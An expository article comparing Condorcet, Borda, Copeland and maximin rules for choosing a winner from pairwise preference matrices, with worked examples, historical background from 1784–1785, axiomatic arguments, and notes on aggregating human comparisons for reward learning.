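# Condorcet, Borda and maximin winners: three ways to pick a best option from pairwise preferences

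## The matrix of pairwise contests

In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two options, i and j, and says which is better. Such comparisons can come from voters, whose rankings compare every pair of candidates at once, from chess games, or from people choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The results fit into a square table, the preference matrix, with one row and one column per option. The entry P(i,j) is the share of comparisons between i and j that i won or, when the aim is to predict the next comparison, the probability that i will win it.

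Which option is best depends on the rule applied to the matrix. Under the Condorcet rule, the best option is the one that beats every rival by a majority. Under the Borda rule, it is the one with the highest average result, and under the maximin rule, it is the one whose worst result is least bad. The three rules often pick the same option. When they don't, election organisers have to choose a rule, and so do engineers who train language models on human comparisons.

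### Filling in the entries

The simplest source for the matrix is a set of ranked ballots. The entry P(i,j) is the share of ballots that place i above j. If 60 of 100 voters put C above D, then P(C,D) = 0.60 and P(D,C) = 0.40. The two entries always sum to 1, so a matrix for n options holds only n(n−1)/2 independent numbers, or six for four options. A judge who cannot separate two options can give half a point to each. On average, this is equivalent to tossing a coin, according to *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018), a survey of learning problems in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one won.

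In that setting, the entries are probabilities that nobody observes directly. The learner estimates P(i,j) by dividing i's wins over j by the number of times they have met, so 30 wins in 50 meetings give an estimate of 0.60. The closer the true value is to one half, the more meetings it takes to tell which option is more likely to win.

Why would one judge answer the same question differently on different days? One account gives each option a fixed utility for that judge and adds a random disturbance to each at the moment of choice. The option with the higher total wins. Another account supposes that the judge has several complete rankings in mind and draws one at random each time. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, write the resulting entry as a sum:

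P(i,j) = the total probability of all rankings that place i above j.

The same formula applies to ballots if we replace the probability of a ranking with the share of voters who hold it. One person whose ranking varies and a group of voters with fixed rankings can therefore produce the same matrix. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision* applies the formula to individuals, each of whom chose 15 times between the two items in every pair from a set of five.

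Comparisons collected to train language models usually mix the two sources, because many people take part and each of them is somewhat unsure. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the pooled entry for n annotators as a plain average,

P(i,j) = (1/n) × [P₁(i,j) + P₂(i,j) + … + Pₙ(i,j)],

where Pₖ(i,j) is the probability that annotator k prefers i to j.

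### What an entry of 0.60 can mean

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes two different populations that would both average to an entry of 0.60. In one, every person picks i over j with probability 0.6. In the other, 60% of people always pick i and the remaining 40% always pick j. None of the three rules can distinguish these populations, because all three use only the matrix.

The main thing missing from the matrix is the strength of people's preferences. Rankings don't contain it either, because a ballot with i above j looks the same whether the voter cares a great deal or is breaking a tie. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes this point about voting rules in general. A single person's noisy choices do contain it, since someone who picks i over j 99 times in 100 presumably sees a bigger gap than someone who picks i 55 times. But pooling the noisy choices of different,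 unlabelled people obscures this information again.

Two populations can produce the same matrix even though a different option has the higher average utility in each. Suppose first that everybody picks i over j with probability 0.60. Under the usual logistic model (formula below), each person then values i above j by 0.41 units of utility. Now suppose instead that two thirds of people pick i with probability 0.895 and the other third with probability 0.01. The matrix entry is still 0.60, but the larger group values i above j by 2.14 units and the smaller group values j above i by 4.60, so on average people are better off with j by about 0.10 units.

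More data would not help, because Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that with at least two options and two types of user, anonymous comparisons cannot reveal how the options rank by average utility. They also show that it helps to know that the same person made two of the judgements. Suppose each person answers the same question twice, and the two answers are independent given that person's tastes. Both answers then favour i in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases in the population where everyone is unsure, and in 60% of cases in the population of firm believers. Shirali and colleagues use paired judgements of this kind to estimate how widely people's preferences spread around the average, which standard estimators cannot do consistently from anonymous data. This gives a better, though still inexact, approximation to average utility.

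### Wins, cycles and the Bradley-Terry model

Option i beats option j when P(i,j) is greater than 1/2, and the two tie when it is exactly 1/2. The margin of a win is P(i,j) − 1/2, so an entry of 0.52 is a win with a margin of 0.02. Writers on elections often define the margin as the difference between the two options' shares, P(i,j) − P(j,i), which is twice as large.

Pairwise wins do not always form a ranking. Si gives the classic case, in which three equal groups hold the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, which arises from combining the rankings, even though each person's own ranking is consistent.

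The most widely used statistical model of pairwise data rules cycles out. It gives each option i a positive strength π(i), or equivalently a score s(i) = log π(i), and sets

P(i,j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))).

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of one unit gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it is named after them. Modelling noisy choice as utility plus a random disturbance leads to the same formula if the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve.

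Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, which is easy to check by hand. In a snack-choice experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's with frequency 0.84, M&M's over Fruit Snacks with frequency 0.58, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks with frequency 0.61. The first two frequencies give odds of 5.25 and 1.38, whose product is 7.25. This corresponds to a frequency of 0.88 for KitKat over Fruit Snacks, far above the observed 0.61.

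Si shows that differences in taste could explain these frequencies just as well as difficulty in comparing snacks as different as KitKat and Fruit Snacks. If 58% of people rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks, 39% put Fruit Snacks first (23 points with KitKat above M&M's and 16 with the reverse), and 3% put Fruit Snacks between the two chocolates, the three frequencies come out exactly right even if no one hesitates over any choice. Across this experiment and another on judgements of image similarity, Si finds that differences between people explain the departures from a single scale well on their own. A single score per option can therefore fail for a population even when it would work for each member. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry judges is not, in general, a Bradley-Terry judge.

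### Two worked matrices

Two small matrices are enough to make the three rules disagree. Each row gives one option's results against the others, followed by its average and its worst result. In the first matrix, A wins every contest narrowly, while B loses narrowly to A and beats the rest by wide margins.

| First matrix | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
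| A | – | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.520 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.48 | – | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.693 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.20 | – | 0.60 | 0.427 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.40 | – | 0.360 | 0.20 |

A beats every other option, so A is the Condorcet winner. A is also the maximin winner, because its worst result, 0.52, is better than B's, 0.48. B is the Borda winner by a clear margin, with a score of 0.693 against A's 0.520.

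The second matrix contains a cycle.

| Second matrix | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.533 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.683 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.30 | – | 0.60 | 0.483 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | – | 0.300 | 0.05 |

Here A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each of the three also beats D, so each has two wins and one loss, and there is no Condorcet winner. The maximin rule still picks A, whose only defeat is narrow, at 0.45. The Borda rule picks B again, with an average of 0.683.

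It would be fair to suspect that numbers like these could arise only from muddled or invented voters. Not every table of numbers can come from people with consistent rankings. Suppose A beats B with 0.9 and B beats C with 0.9. At least 80% of voters must then hold both preferences, and every one of them must also put A above C, so an entry of 0.6 for A against C is impossible. The general form of this test is

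P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

for every choice of three options in every order. For up to five options, a matrix that passes can always come from some mix of consistent rankings, as *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* sets out. (Larger sets need more conditions, and the number explodes. For eight options, Davis-Stober and colleagues cite a lower bound of 488,602,996 inequalities.)

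Both matrices pass, and electorates that produce them are easy to find. The first can come from 100 voters, of whom 52 rank the options ABCD from best to worst, 8 rank them BCDA, 20 BDCA and 20 DCBA. This electorate is polarised, as 52 voters think A is the best option and the other 48 think it is the worst. The second can come from 30 voters who hold ABCD, 15 who hold ACBD, 10 who hold CABD, 40 who hold BDCA and 5 who hold CDAB. Each voter's preferences are consistent in both electorates.

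### Borda and Condorcet, 1784–1785

Two of the three rules are named after members of the Paris Academy of Sciences, and the disagreement between them is about as old as the rules' appearance in print. The commonly used dates are unreliable, so Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, works out the chronology from the Academy's minutes. On 14 July 1784 the Marquis de Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, announced a book on the mathematics of majority decisions. A week later Jean-Charles de Borda, a mathematician and naval officer, read a memoir on elections. According to a note in the printed version, the Academy had already heard these ideas on 16 June 1770, but no historian has found an archival trace of that presentation. Condorcet, who edited the Academy's proceedings, added the memoir to the volume then in press, which was dated 1781 but appeared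 in 1784. Condorcet's *Essai* followed in 1785.

Borda and Condorcet were both attacking the ordinary method of election, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate named most often wins. Borda's example, translated in Barnett's *The French Connection*, has 21 voters. Eight put A first, seven put B first and six put C first, so A wins the ordinary vote. But in pairwise contests, A loses to both B and C by 13 votes to 8.

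Borda and Condorcet used the pairwise counts differently. Borda added them up. In the example, A collects 8 + 8 = 16 votes across its two contests, B collects 21 and C collects 26, so C wins. Condorcet used each count only to establish which option had won that contest and then, as Barnett puts it, discarded the totals. C also wins by Condorcet's method because it beats both rivals, though Borda did not mention this.

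Condorcet saw that pairwise majorities could form a cycle and published an example with 60 voters, of whom 33 prefer A to B, 42 prefer B to C, and 35 prefer C to A. The *Essai* treats such a cycle as a sign of uncertainty among the voters and proposes setting aside the majorities with the least support. Scholars have argued ever since about the exact procedure.

The same book gives an example against Borda's method. Of 81 voters, 30 rank the candidates ABC, 1 ACB, 10 CAB, 29 BAC, 10 BCA and 1 CBA. A beats both other candidates, B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21. But B beats C by 69 to 12, and on Borda's sums B finishes ahead with 109 votes to A's 101. Changing the points for first, second and third place does not put A ahead, because A and B have equally many last places and B has more firsts. In the first matrix above, too, one candidate wins every contest, one of them barely, and the runner-up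 wins elsewhere by a large margin. Condorcet took the example to show that Borda's method shared the defect of the ordinary one. The passage refers to Borda only as a "celebrated Geometer", and no reply from him has been found.

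## The Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner beats every rival by a majority, as A does in the first matrix. Definitions differ only in how they treat ties.

### Strict and weak winners

The usual definition is strict. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, a paper on algorithms that learn from pairwise comparisons, call option i a Condorcet winner if

P(i,j) > 1/2 for every other option j.

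A matrix can have at most one Condorcet winner. Two options i and j can't both qualify, because P(i,j) and P(j,i) would both have to be greater than 1/2, and they always sum to 1.

The weak version allows ties. Yonta Mekuko, Moyouwou and colleagues (2021), in *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules*, require only that

P(i,j) ≥ 1/2 for every other option j,

so a matrix can have several weak winners. Any two of them must tie with each other at exactly 0.50, because neither can lose to the other. Exact ties are unusual in large electorates, but a copy of an option always produces one. If we add an identical twin of A to the first matrix, A no longer beats every rival, because it only draws with its twin. The matrix then has two weak winners and no strict one. Below, "Condorcet winner" on its own means a strict one.

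The second matrix has no winner of either kind, because A, B and C form a cycle and D, the Condorcet loser, loses to all three. Whichever option the group picks, a majority would prefer another: 55% would trade A for C, 60% would trade B for A, 70% would trade C for B, and 95% would trade D for B. Realistic data can also lack a Condorcet winner. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) found that, in simulated comparisons of web-search algorithms, Condorcet winners quickly became rarer as the number of algorithms grew.

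### Condorcet-consistent rules

Since there may be no Condorcet winner, an election needs a fallback. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Two Condorcet-consistent rules can therefore disagree only when there is no Condorcet winner.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes several such rules. Black's procedure falls back on the Borda rule, so it picks B in the second matrix. The method of Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, picks the option that is closest to being a Condorcet winner. It counts how many times voters would have to swap two neighbouring options on their ballots before a given option beat all the others. Among the 100 voters who produced the second matrix, A needs only six swaps, by voters who rank C immediately above A. B needs 11, C needs 21, and D needs at least 63, so Dodgson's method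 picks A. (With many options and voters, finding Dodgson's winner is computationally hard.)

The Borda rule is not Condorcet-consistent, since it picks B in the first matrix. Changing how many points each place on the ballot earns does not solve the problem. Peter Fishburn proved in 1974 that, for any number of options m ≥ 3, some electorate has a Condorcet winner that scores lower than at least m − 2 other options, however many points each place earns, as long as a higher place never earns fewer than a lower one. With ten options, for example, the Condorcet winner can come ninth.

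A Condorcet-consistent rule cannot guarantee that an option which wins in two separate groups will also win when they merge. With four or more options, any such rule will, in some elections, give some voters a better result if they stay at home.

### The argument from majority rule

The main argument for electing the Condorcet winner has three premises:

1. When there are only two options, the one that the majority prefers should win.
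2. The best of many options is the one that would win every two-way contest.
3. Any other choice leaves a majority that would rather switch.

The case for majority rule between two options rests partly on a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952. May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. It treats all voters alike, it treats both options alike, it never rejects an option everyone prefers, and if an option that is winning or tied gains a supporter, that option wins outright.

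None of May's conditions concerns how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. *Majority Judgment vs Majority Rule* therefore rejects both majority rule, even for two candidates, and Condorcet consistency. It proposes that voters grade the candidates and that the highest median grade wins. Suppose that three of five voters put B one grade above A: the first gives B "very good" and A "good", the second gives B "good" and A "acceptable", and the third gives B "acceptable" and A "poor". The other two voters grade A "excellent" and "very good" but grade B "poor" and "reject". B wins the majority vote by 3 to 2, but A wins on grades because its median is "good" and B's is only "acceptable". The population described earlier, in which 60% of choices favoured i although people were on average better off with j, poses the same problem for majority rule. May's argument is most convincing when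 nobody can measure how strong preferences are, or when the group has decided that their strength should not count.

Condorcet's own argument for extending majority rule to many options used an example with 60 voters, which Barnett translates. A has 23 first places, B has 19 and C has 18, so A wins an ordinary election. But C beats A by 37 to 23 and beats B by 41 to 19. Condorcet treated "C is the best" as two propositions, "C is better than A" and "C is better than B", and a majority supports each of them. (This is a good argument against the ordinary method, though not against Borda's, which also picks C.)

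Yet the two majorities contain different people. Only 18 of the 60 voters accept both propositions, since accepting both means ranking C first. There may even be no voter who belongs to every majority. If three equal groups put A, B and D first, respectively, and all put C second, then C beats each of the others by two to one, though no voter ranks C first. Supporters of Condorcet's rule can reasonably call C a good compromise, but they cannot call it the majority's favourite. So extending majority rule from two options to many needs its own justification.

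Yonta Mekuko and colleagues define a condition called top consistency. It concerns what happens when two options are moved to the top of every ballot, without changing which of the two is higher. Some options may be among the winners every time they are moved up, whichever option moves up with them. Top consistency requires that, if there are any such options, they are exactly the winners on the original ballots. Yonta Mekuko and colleagues prove that all Condorcet-consistent rules satisfy this condition and that rules awarding points for places do not. Together with some modest requirements for elections in which everyone ranks the same two options at the top, the condition singles out the Condorcet-consistent rules. Anyone who accepts those requirements but rejects Condorcet consistency must therefore think that a third option's position can matter to the choice between two others.

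The mathematician Donald Saari disputes A's win in Condorcet's example against Borda, where A beats B by 41 to 40 among 81 voters. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, starts with two groups of voters. Thirty voters split equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and another three hold ACB, CBA and BAC, one each. Within each group, every candidate comes first, second and third equally often, so Saari holds that the votes should cancel out. Of the remaining 48 voters, 20 hold ABC and 28 hold BAC, which puts B clearly ahead. A's one-vote victory depends on the group of 30, in which A beats B by 20 to 10.

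If C had not stood, those 30 votes would not cancel out, because 20 of the 30 voters prefer A to B. Saari's symmetry appears only if C's position counts in the comparison of A and B, and whether it should count is the point in dispute. In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (Risse, 2005), Mathias Risse argues that Saari's case for Borda fails, but also that Condorcet's defenders have no argument that would convince Borda's defenders. This seems right, at least for the cancellation argument.

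The premise about switching is an argument from stability. If the group in the first matrix picks B, 52 of the 100 voters would prefer A and could vote to replace B. If it picks A, no majority prefers any other option. Stability matters a great deal in a committee that can reopen its decisions at every meeting, but less when a decision is final, or when the majority is small and the minority has much to lose. In the electorate behind the first matrix, the 48 voters who prefer B to A all rank A last, while nobody ranks B last.

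Many people seem to mind that sort of outcome. Ambuehl and Bernheim, in *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, studied how people choose on behalf of others when they know how those others rank the options. Most put more weight on sparing people their last choice than on giving them their first. An earlier version of the paper, *Interpreting the Will of the People*, reports that few participants followed majoritarian rules and that rules promoting compromise were common. Evidence about what people find fair can't settle what is fair, but it counts against the idea that the Condorcet winner is what everyone means by the will of the group.

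### Narrow wins and wide ones

The first matrix is the strongest case against the Condorcet rule. A's margins over one half add up to 0.06 and B's to 0.58, yet the rule picks A. It would still pick A if B's victories over C and D were nearly unanimous.

A defender can reply that margins need not measure strength of preference. The ballots behind the first matrix are consistent with very different strengths of preference. Suppose the 52 voters who rank A first value it at 10 and everything else at 1 or less, and the other 48 value every option between 0 and 1. A's average value is then at least 5.2, and B's is at most 1. Now suppose the same ballots come from voters with different values. The 52 value A at 10 and B at 9. The other 48 value A at 0, and they value B at 10 if they rank it first (28 voters) and at 5 if they rank it third (20 voters). A's average is 5.2 again, but B's is 8.48.

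According to Barnett, Borda gave the places equally spaced points because he saw no reason to think that a voter's first choice was further above the second than the second was above the third. But that doesn't show that the gaps are equal, so a defender of Condorcet can say it is safer to use only the order.

This reply weakens the case for B but adds little support for A. If the matrix cannot show how strongly people feel, it cannot show that the 52 voters have more at stake than the 48. Margins do measure strength of preference when they come from a single judge whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but such a judge could not produce the first matrix. With 0.52 for A over B and 0.80 for B over C, the model implies about 0.81 for A over C, not the 0.52 in the matrix.

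### The Copeland winner

When there is no Condorcet winner, the nearest substitute is the option that wins the most contests. This is the Copeland winner, named after Arthur Copeland, who advocated the rule in a 1951 lecture. The philosopher Ramon Llull had described a version of it in 1299. An option's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats. Among n options, a Condorcet winner scores n − 1, and every other option loses at least once, so it scores at most n − 2. The Copeland rule is therefore Condorcet-consistent, meaning that it picks the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. At least one option always has the highest score, so a learning algorithm always has a target. Zoghi and colleagues chose the rule as a natural and simple extension of the Condorcet winner.

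Several options often tie for the highest score. In the second matrix, A, B and C have two wins each, so the rule eliminates only D. Counting more ballots in the same proportions would not break the tie, because it comes from the cycle among A, B and C.

Dudík and colleagues also object that a Copeland winner can lose to an option that is not a Copeland winner. In their example with five options, one option has three wins and the others have at most two, but the first has only a 0.25 chance against one of the options with two. This objection is weak on its own, since every option loses to some other option when there are no ties and no Condorcet winner. It is stronger because they offer an alternative, the von Neumann winner, which is a lottery over options with at least an even chance against each of them.

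Their other objection concerns clones, meaning copies of an option already in the set. Suppose we add a copy of A to the second matrix. C beats A, so it also beats the copy and now has three wins. B loses to both and stays at two wins, as do A and its copy, which draw with each other. C now wins alone instead of tying with A and B, although nobody's preferences have changed. If a draw counts as a win, A, its copy and C share first place. If losses count against an option, C still wins alone. B no longer shares first place under any of these three scoring rules.

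Dudík and colleagues consider this a major drawback, because an algorithm that chooses from a large set of strategies may well be choosing among many identical ones. How much this matters in practice is less clear. In matrices they sampled from web-search data, the von Neumann winner gave some probability to at least one Copeland winner in more than 99.9% of cases.

### Entries close to one half

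The Condorcet and Copeland rules treat an entry of 0.51 like one of 0.99 but unlike one of 0.49, so a few ballots can change the winner. In the electorate behind the first matrix, 52 voters rank the options ABCD. If two of them swap A and B, the contest between A and B ends 50 to 50, and both are weak Condorcet winners. If a third voter does the same, B becomes the strict Condorcet winner.

Raising even the weakest option on a few ballots can leave no Condorcet winner. Suppose instead that three of the 52 voters move D from last place to first. D then beats A by 51 to 49, while A still beats B and B still beats D. This is a cycle, and there is no longer a Condorcet winner. D's average result is still the lowest of the four, and B's average falls only from 0.693 to 0.683. Small changes can also create a Condorcet winner. In the second matrix, A becomes one if six voters swap A and C.

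Sampling error has similar effects. Suppose a researcher doesn't know the first matrix and estimates it from 100 independent comparisons of each pair. A beats any given rival in about 62% of samples, but beats all three in only about 24%. B appears to be the Condorcet winner in about 31%, because its wins over C and D are nearly certain and it only has to beat A by chance. The researcher is therefore more likely to find the wrong Condorcet winner than the right one, and the remaining 45% of samples have no Condorcet winner. Reducing the standard error of each estimate to 0.01, half of A's margin, takes about 2,500 comparisons per pair.

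## The Borda winner

The Borda rule needs no fallback for cycles, because it depends on each option's average result and not on who wins each contest.

### Row averages and rank points

An option's Borda score is the average of its row in the preference matrix. With n options,

Borda(i) = [the sum of P(i,j) over all rivals j] / (n − 1).

In the first matrix, B's row contains 0.48, 0.80 and 0.80, so its Borda score is 0.693.

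Most people know the rule in a different form, in which voters rank the options and each place on the ballot earns points. With four options, first place earns 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0. The two forms always put the options in the same order.

1. On any one ballot, an option's points equal the number of options below it. First place out of four earns 3 points because three options are below.
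2. Each option below i is a pairwise contest in which that voter sides with i. Adding up i's points over all the ballots therefore counts every vote that i receives in all its pairwise contests. With V voters, the contest against j contributes V × P(i,j) votes.
3. Option i's total is therefore V × (n − 1) × Borda(i). Since V and n − 1 are the same for every option, the option with the most points also has the highest Borda score.

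Of the 100 voters behind the first matrix, 28 rank B first, 52 rank it second and 20 rank it third, which gives B 84 + 104 + 20 = 208 points. Dividing 208 by 100 × 3 gives 0.693 again. A has 156 points, C has 128 and D has 108.

Borda's memoir, translated in De Grazia's *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System* (1953), contains this proof for three candidates. A first place is worth two votes in the pairwise contests, a second place one and a third place none. Borda recommended ranked ballots because holding a separate election for every pair becomes too much work when there are many candidates.

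The equivalence holds only if the points go down in equal steps. If first place earned a bonus, the totals would depend on how many first places each option had, and the matrix does not contain that information.

### The choice of rivals

*Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) defines an option's Borda score as the probability that it beats a rival drawn uniformly at random. Drawing rivals from a different distribution can change which option scores highest.

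Suppose that the rival is option j with probability q(j), and that an option facing itself wins half the time. Option i's score is then the sum of q(j) × P(i,j) over all options j. Equal probabilities give the usual Borda order. In the first matrix, A's chance of winning is 0.02 higher than B's when the rival is A or B, and 0.28 lower when the rival is C or D. A therefore scores higher than B only if C and D together make up less than one fifteenth of the rivals, whereas they make up half under the usual definition.

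So whether B is the Borda winner depends on the other options in the field as well as on B. Whether the field should have this influence depends on where it came from. If a shop will show each customer two designs at random from its catalogue, the chance of beating a random design is what matters. Using an average over the field to pick a winner is harder to justify when the options are whatever people happened to nominate.

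The same issue affects how researchers calculate the score. An option's overall share of wins equals its Borda score only if it has met every rival equally often. If 80% of B's comparisons were against A and 10% each against C and D, B would win about 54% of them, well below its Borda score of 0.693. The remedy is to estimate each entry separately and then average the row. (Reward models fitted to unevenly sampled comparisons have a related problem.)

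### Always a winner, never the Condorcet loser

Every matrix has a Borda winner, because any finite list of averages has a largest value. Two options can tie for first place, but the probability of a tie is zero if the matrix is drawn uniformly at random (Tuynman and Mathieu, 2026, *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems*).

The Borda winner is also never a Condorcet loser, meaning an option that loses to every rival. Because P(i,j) and P(j,i) sum to 1 for each pair, the average of all the entries is 1/2, and so is the average of all the Borda scores. A Condorcet loser's entries are all below 1/2, so its score is below average and some other option must score higher. In the second matrix, for example, D loses every contest and scores 0.300. The ordinary method of election can elect a Condorcet loser, as it did in Borda's example with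 21 voters, where the winner lost both pairwise contests.

The same argument in reverse shows that a Condorcet winner always scores above 1/2. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) describes a rule Nanson proposed in 1883 that uses this fact. It deletes every option whose Borda score is 1/2 or less, recalculates the scores among the remaining options, and repeats. A Condorcet winner survives every round, so Nanson's rule is Condorcet-consistent. In both worked matrices, the plain Borda rule picks B, while Nanson's rule deletes C and D in the first round, and A then beats B.

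### Breadth of support

The case for stopping there is that B's wide victories over C and D are evidence in its favour, and the Condorcet rule ignores their size. Jamieson and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which people choose the better of two T-shirt designs. Design X beats every other design with probability 0.51. Design Y beats X with probability 0.49 and all the rest with probability 1.00. With ten designs, X's Borda score is 0.51 and Y's is 0.94. Jamieson and colleagues think it is clear that Y should win.

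The example favors Y more strongly than it first appears. If everyone has a consistent ranking, these numbers can arise only when 51% of people rank X first and Y second, and the other 49% rank Y first and X last. Everyone then ranks Y first or second, while almost half rank X last, so a shop that can print only one shirt would do well to print Y.

The 51% might still love X and find all the other designs about equally dull, in which case X could have the higher average utility. The matrix can't rule this out, but Y looks like the better guess for someone who has only the matrix.

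Borda winners also tend to be less sensitive to sampling error. Suppose again that a researcher estimates the first matrix from 100 comparisons of each pair. The estimates correctly identify A as the Condorcet winner in only about 24% of samples, but they correctly identify B as the Borda winner in more than 99.9%. This is because B has a large lead in Borda score (0.173), whereas A's place as Condorcet winner depends on three entries of 0.52. If two options had nearly equal Borda scores, it would be hard to tell which was the Borda winner.

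### Young's axioms and reinforcement

A different kind of argument starts from general conditions that a good rule should meet and shows that only one rule meets them all. Peyton Young published the best-known argument of this kind for the Borda rule in 1974. It has four conditions:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins.
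- Cancellation: if every pair of options is tied, all the options tie for first place.
- Reinforcement, which Young called consistency: if two separate groups have one or more winners in common, then those common winners are exactly the winners when the groups merge.

The Borda rule meets the last condition because points add up. An option with the most points in each of two groups has the most points in total.

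The proof relies mainly on reinforcement. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, cite a related theorem of Young's that any rule that treats voters alike and options alike and satisfies reinforcement must award points for places, possibly with a second set of points to break ties. Cancellation then requires equal steps in points between places. Suppose one voter ranks three options ABC and another ranks them CBA. Every pair is tied, so all three options must tie. A and C each get one first place and one last place, while B gets two second places. These totals are equal only if second place is worth halfway between first and last. Faithfulness ensures that higher places earn more points.

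Nitzan and Rubinstein, in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, prove a similar result without assuming that each person's comparisons form a ranking. They replace faithfulness with monotonicity, which roughly means that extra support can't hurt an option. Their version is useful for data in which an individual's choices can form a cycle.

Many Condorcet-consistent rules, including the maximin rule, satisfy neutrality, faithfulness and cancellation. The dispute is therefore about reinforcement, which no Condorcet-consistent rule can satisfy when there are three or more options.

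The second matrix shows why. It has no Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent rule can pick any option. Suppose it picks A, as Dodgson's method does, and that a second group has 50 voters, of whom 27 rank the options ACBD and 23 rank them CABD. A is the Condorcet winner in this group, since it beats C by 27 to 23 and beats B and D unanimously. Reinforcement therefore requires A to win when the groups merge. But among all 150 voters, C beats A by 78 to 72, B by 80 to 70 and D by 110 to 40, so C is the Condorcet winner and the rule must pick it.

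The trick works whichever option the rule picks in the first group. If there is no Condorcet winner, some other option beats the chosen one (or, in special cases, ties with it). We can then add a large group of voters who all rank these two options at the top, with very slightly more of them preferring the chosen one. Young and Levenglick give a short general proof along these lines.

The economist Hervé Moulin asked in a 2022 lecture how many voters it takes for the conflict to arise. Brandt and colleagues answered his question for three candidates with the help of a computer search. Every Condorcet-consistent rule violates reinforcement once elections can have eight voters, but some refined versions of the maximin rule satisfy it for up to seven.

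It seems odd that A can win in both halves of an electorate and lose in the whole. A defender of the Condorcet rule can reply that the names of the two winners leave out important information. In the first group, 55 of 100 voters preferred C to A, and A won only because C lost heavily to B. Everyone in the second group preferred C to B, which was enough to reverse that defeat in the whole electorate and remove the only objection to C.

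The conflict is also limited in scope, because reinforcement can fail only when at least one of the groups has no Condorcet winner. If A is the Condorcet winner in both groups, A has a majority against every rival in each, and therefore in the merged electorate too. How much the objection matters thus depends on how common cycles are.

Young and Levenglick found that the conflict disappears if the aim is a full ranking instead of a winner. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the voters' ballots on the fewest pairs. It puts a Condorcet winner first, and if two groups arrive at the same full ranking, so does the merged group. But two groups that agree only on first place can get a different winner when they merge.

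### Maskin's argument from independence

The economist Eric Maskin's newer argument for the Borda rule relies much less on reinforcement. It begins with Kenneth Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ranking of x and y to depend only on how each person ranks x against y. Arrow proved that no reasonable method of ranking three or more options can always satisfy this condition.

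*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2025) shows with two elections that the Borda rule violates Arrow's condition. In the first, 45% of voters rank the options xzy and 55% rank them yxz. With 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, x gets 245 points per 100 voters and y gets 210. In the second, the 45% move z to the bottom, changing their ranking to xyz. Now y gets 255 points and x still gets 245. The order of x and y has flipped, although no voter has changed which of the two they prefer.

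Maskin thinks this is a reasonable response to the ballots. Putting z between x and y suggests that a voter sees a large gap between x and y. If a voter's utilities for three options are random numbers between 0 and 1, for example, the expected gap is 0.50 between the first and third but only 0.25 between neighbours. Maskin proves that the gap is larger on average whenever an observer has no prior reason to treat the options differently. This is a natural assumption for someone who chooses a voting rule before knowing what the options will be.

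Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition. The group's ranking of x and y may depend only on how each person orders them and how many other options that person puts between them. This still rules out plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first places wins. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio in that order, 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins with 40%, even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If the 25% move Rubio to last place, Kasich wins with 60%. No voter has changed the order of Kasich and Trump or the number of candidates between them, so the weakened condition does not allow this reversal.

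By Maskin's theorem, the Borda rule is the only method of ranking the options that satisfies the modified condition and a few others. The method must work for every set of ballots, treat voters alike and options alike, respond to added support, and not jump when the proportions of voters change very slightly. It must also satisfy a much weaker form of reinforcement. If separate groups produce the same complete ranking without ties, the top option in that ranking must also come top when the groups merge. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules also meet this weaker requirement, so it does not favour Borda over Condorcet as Young's version does.

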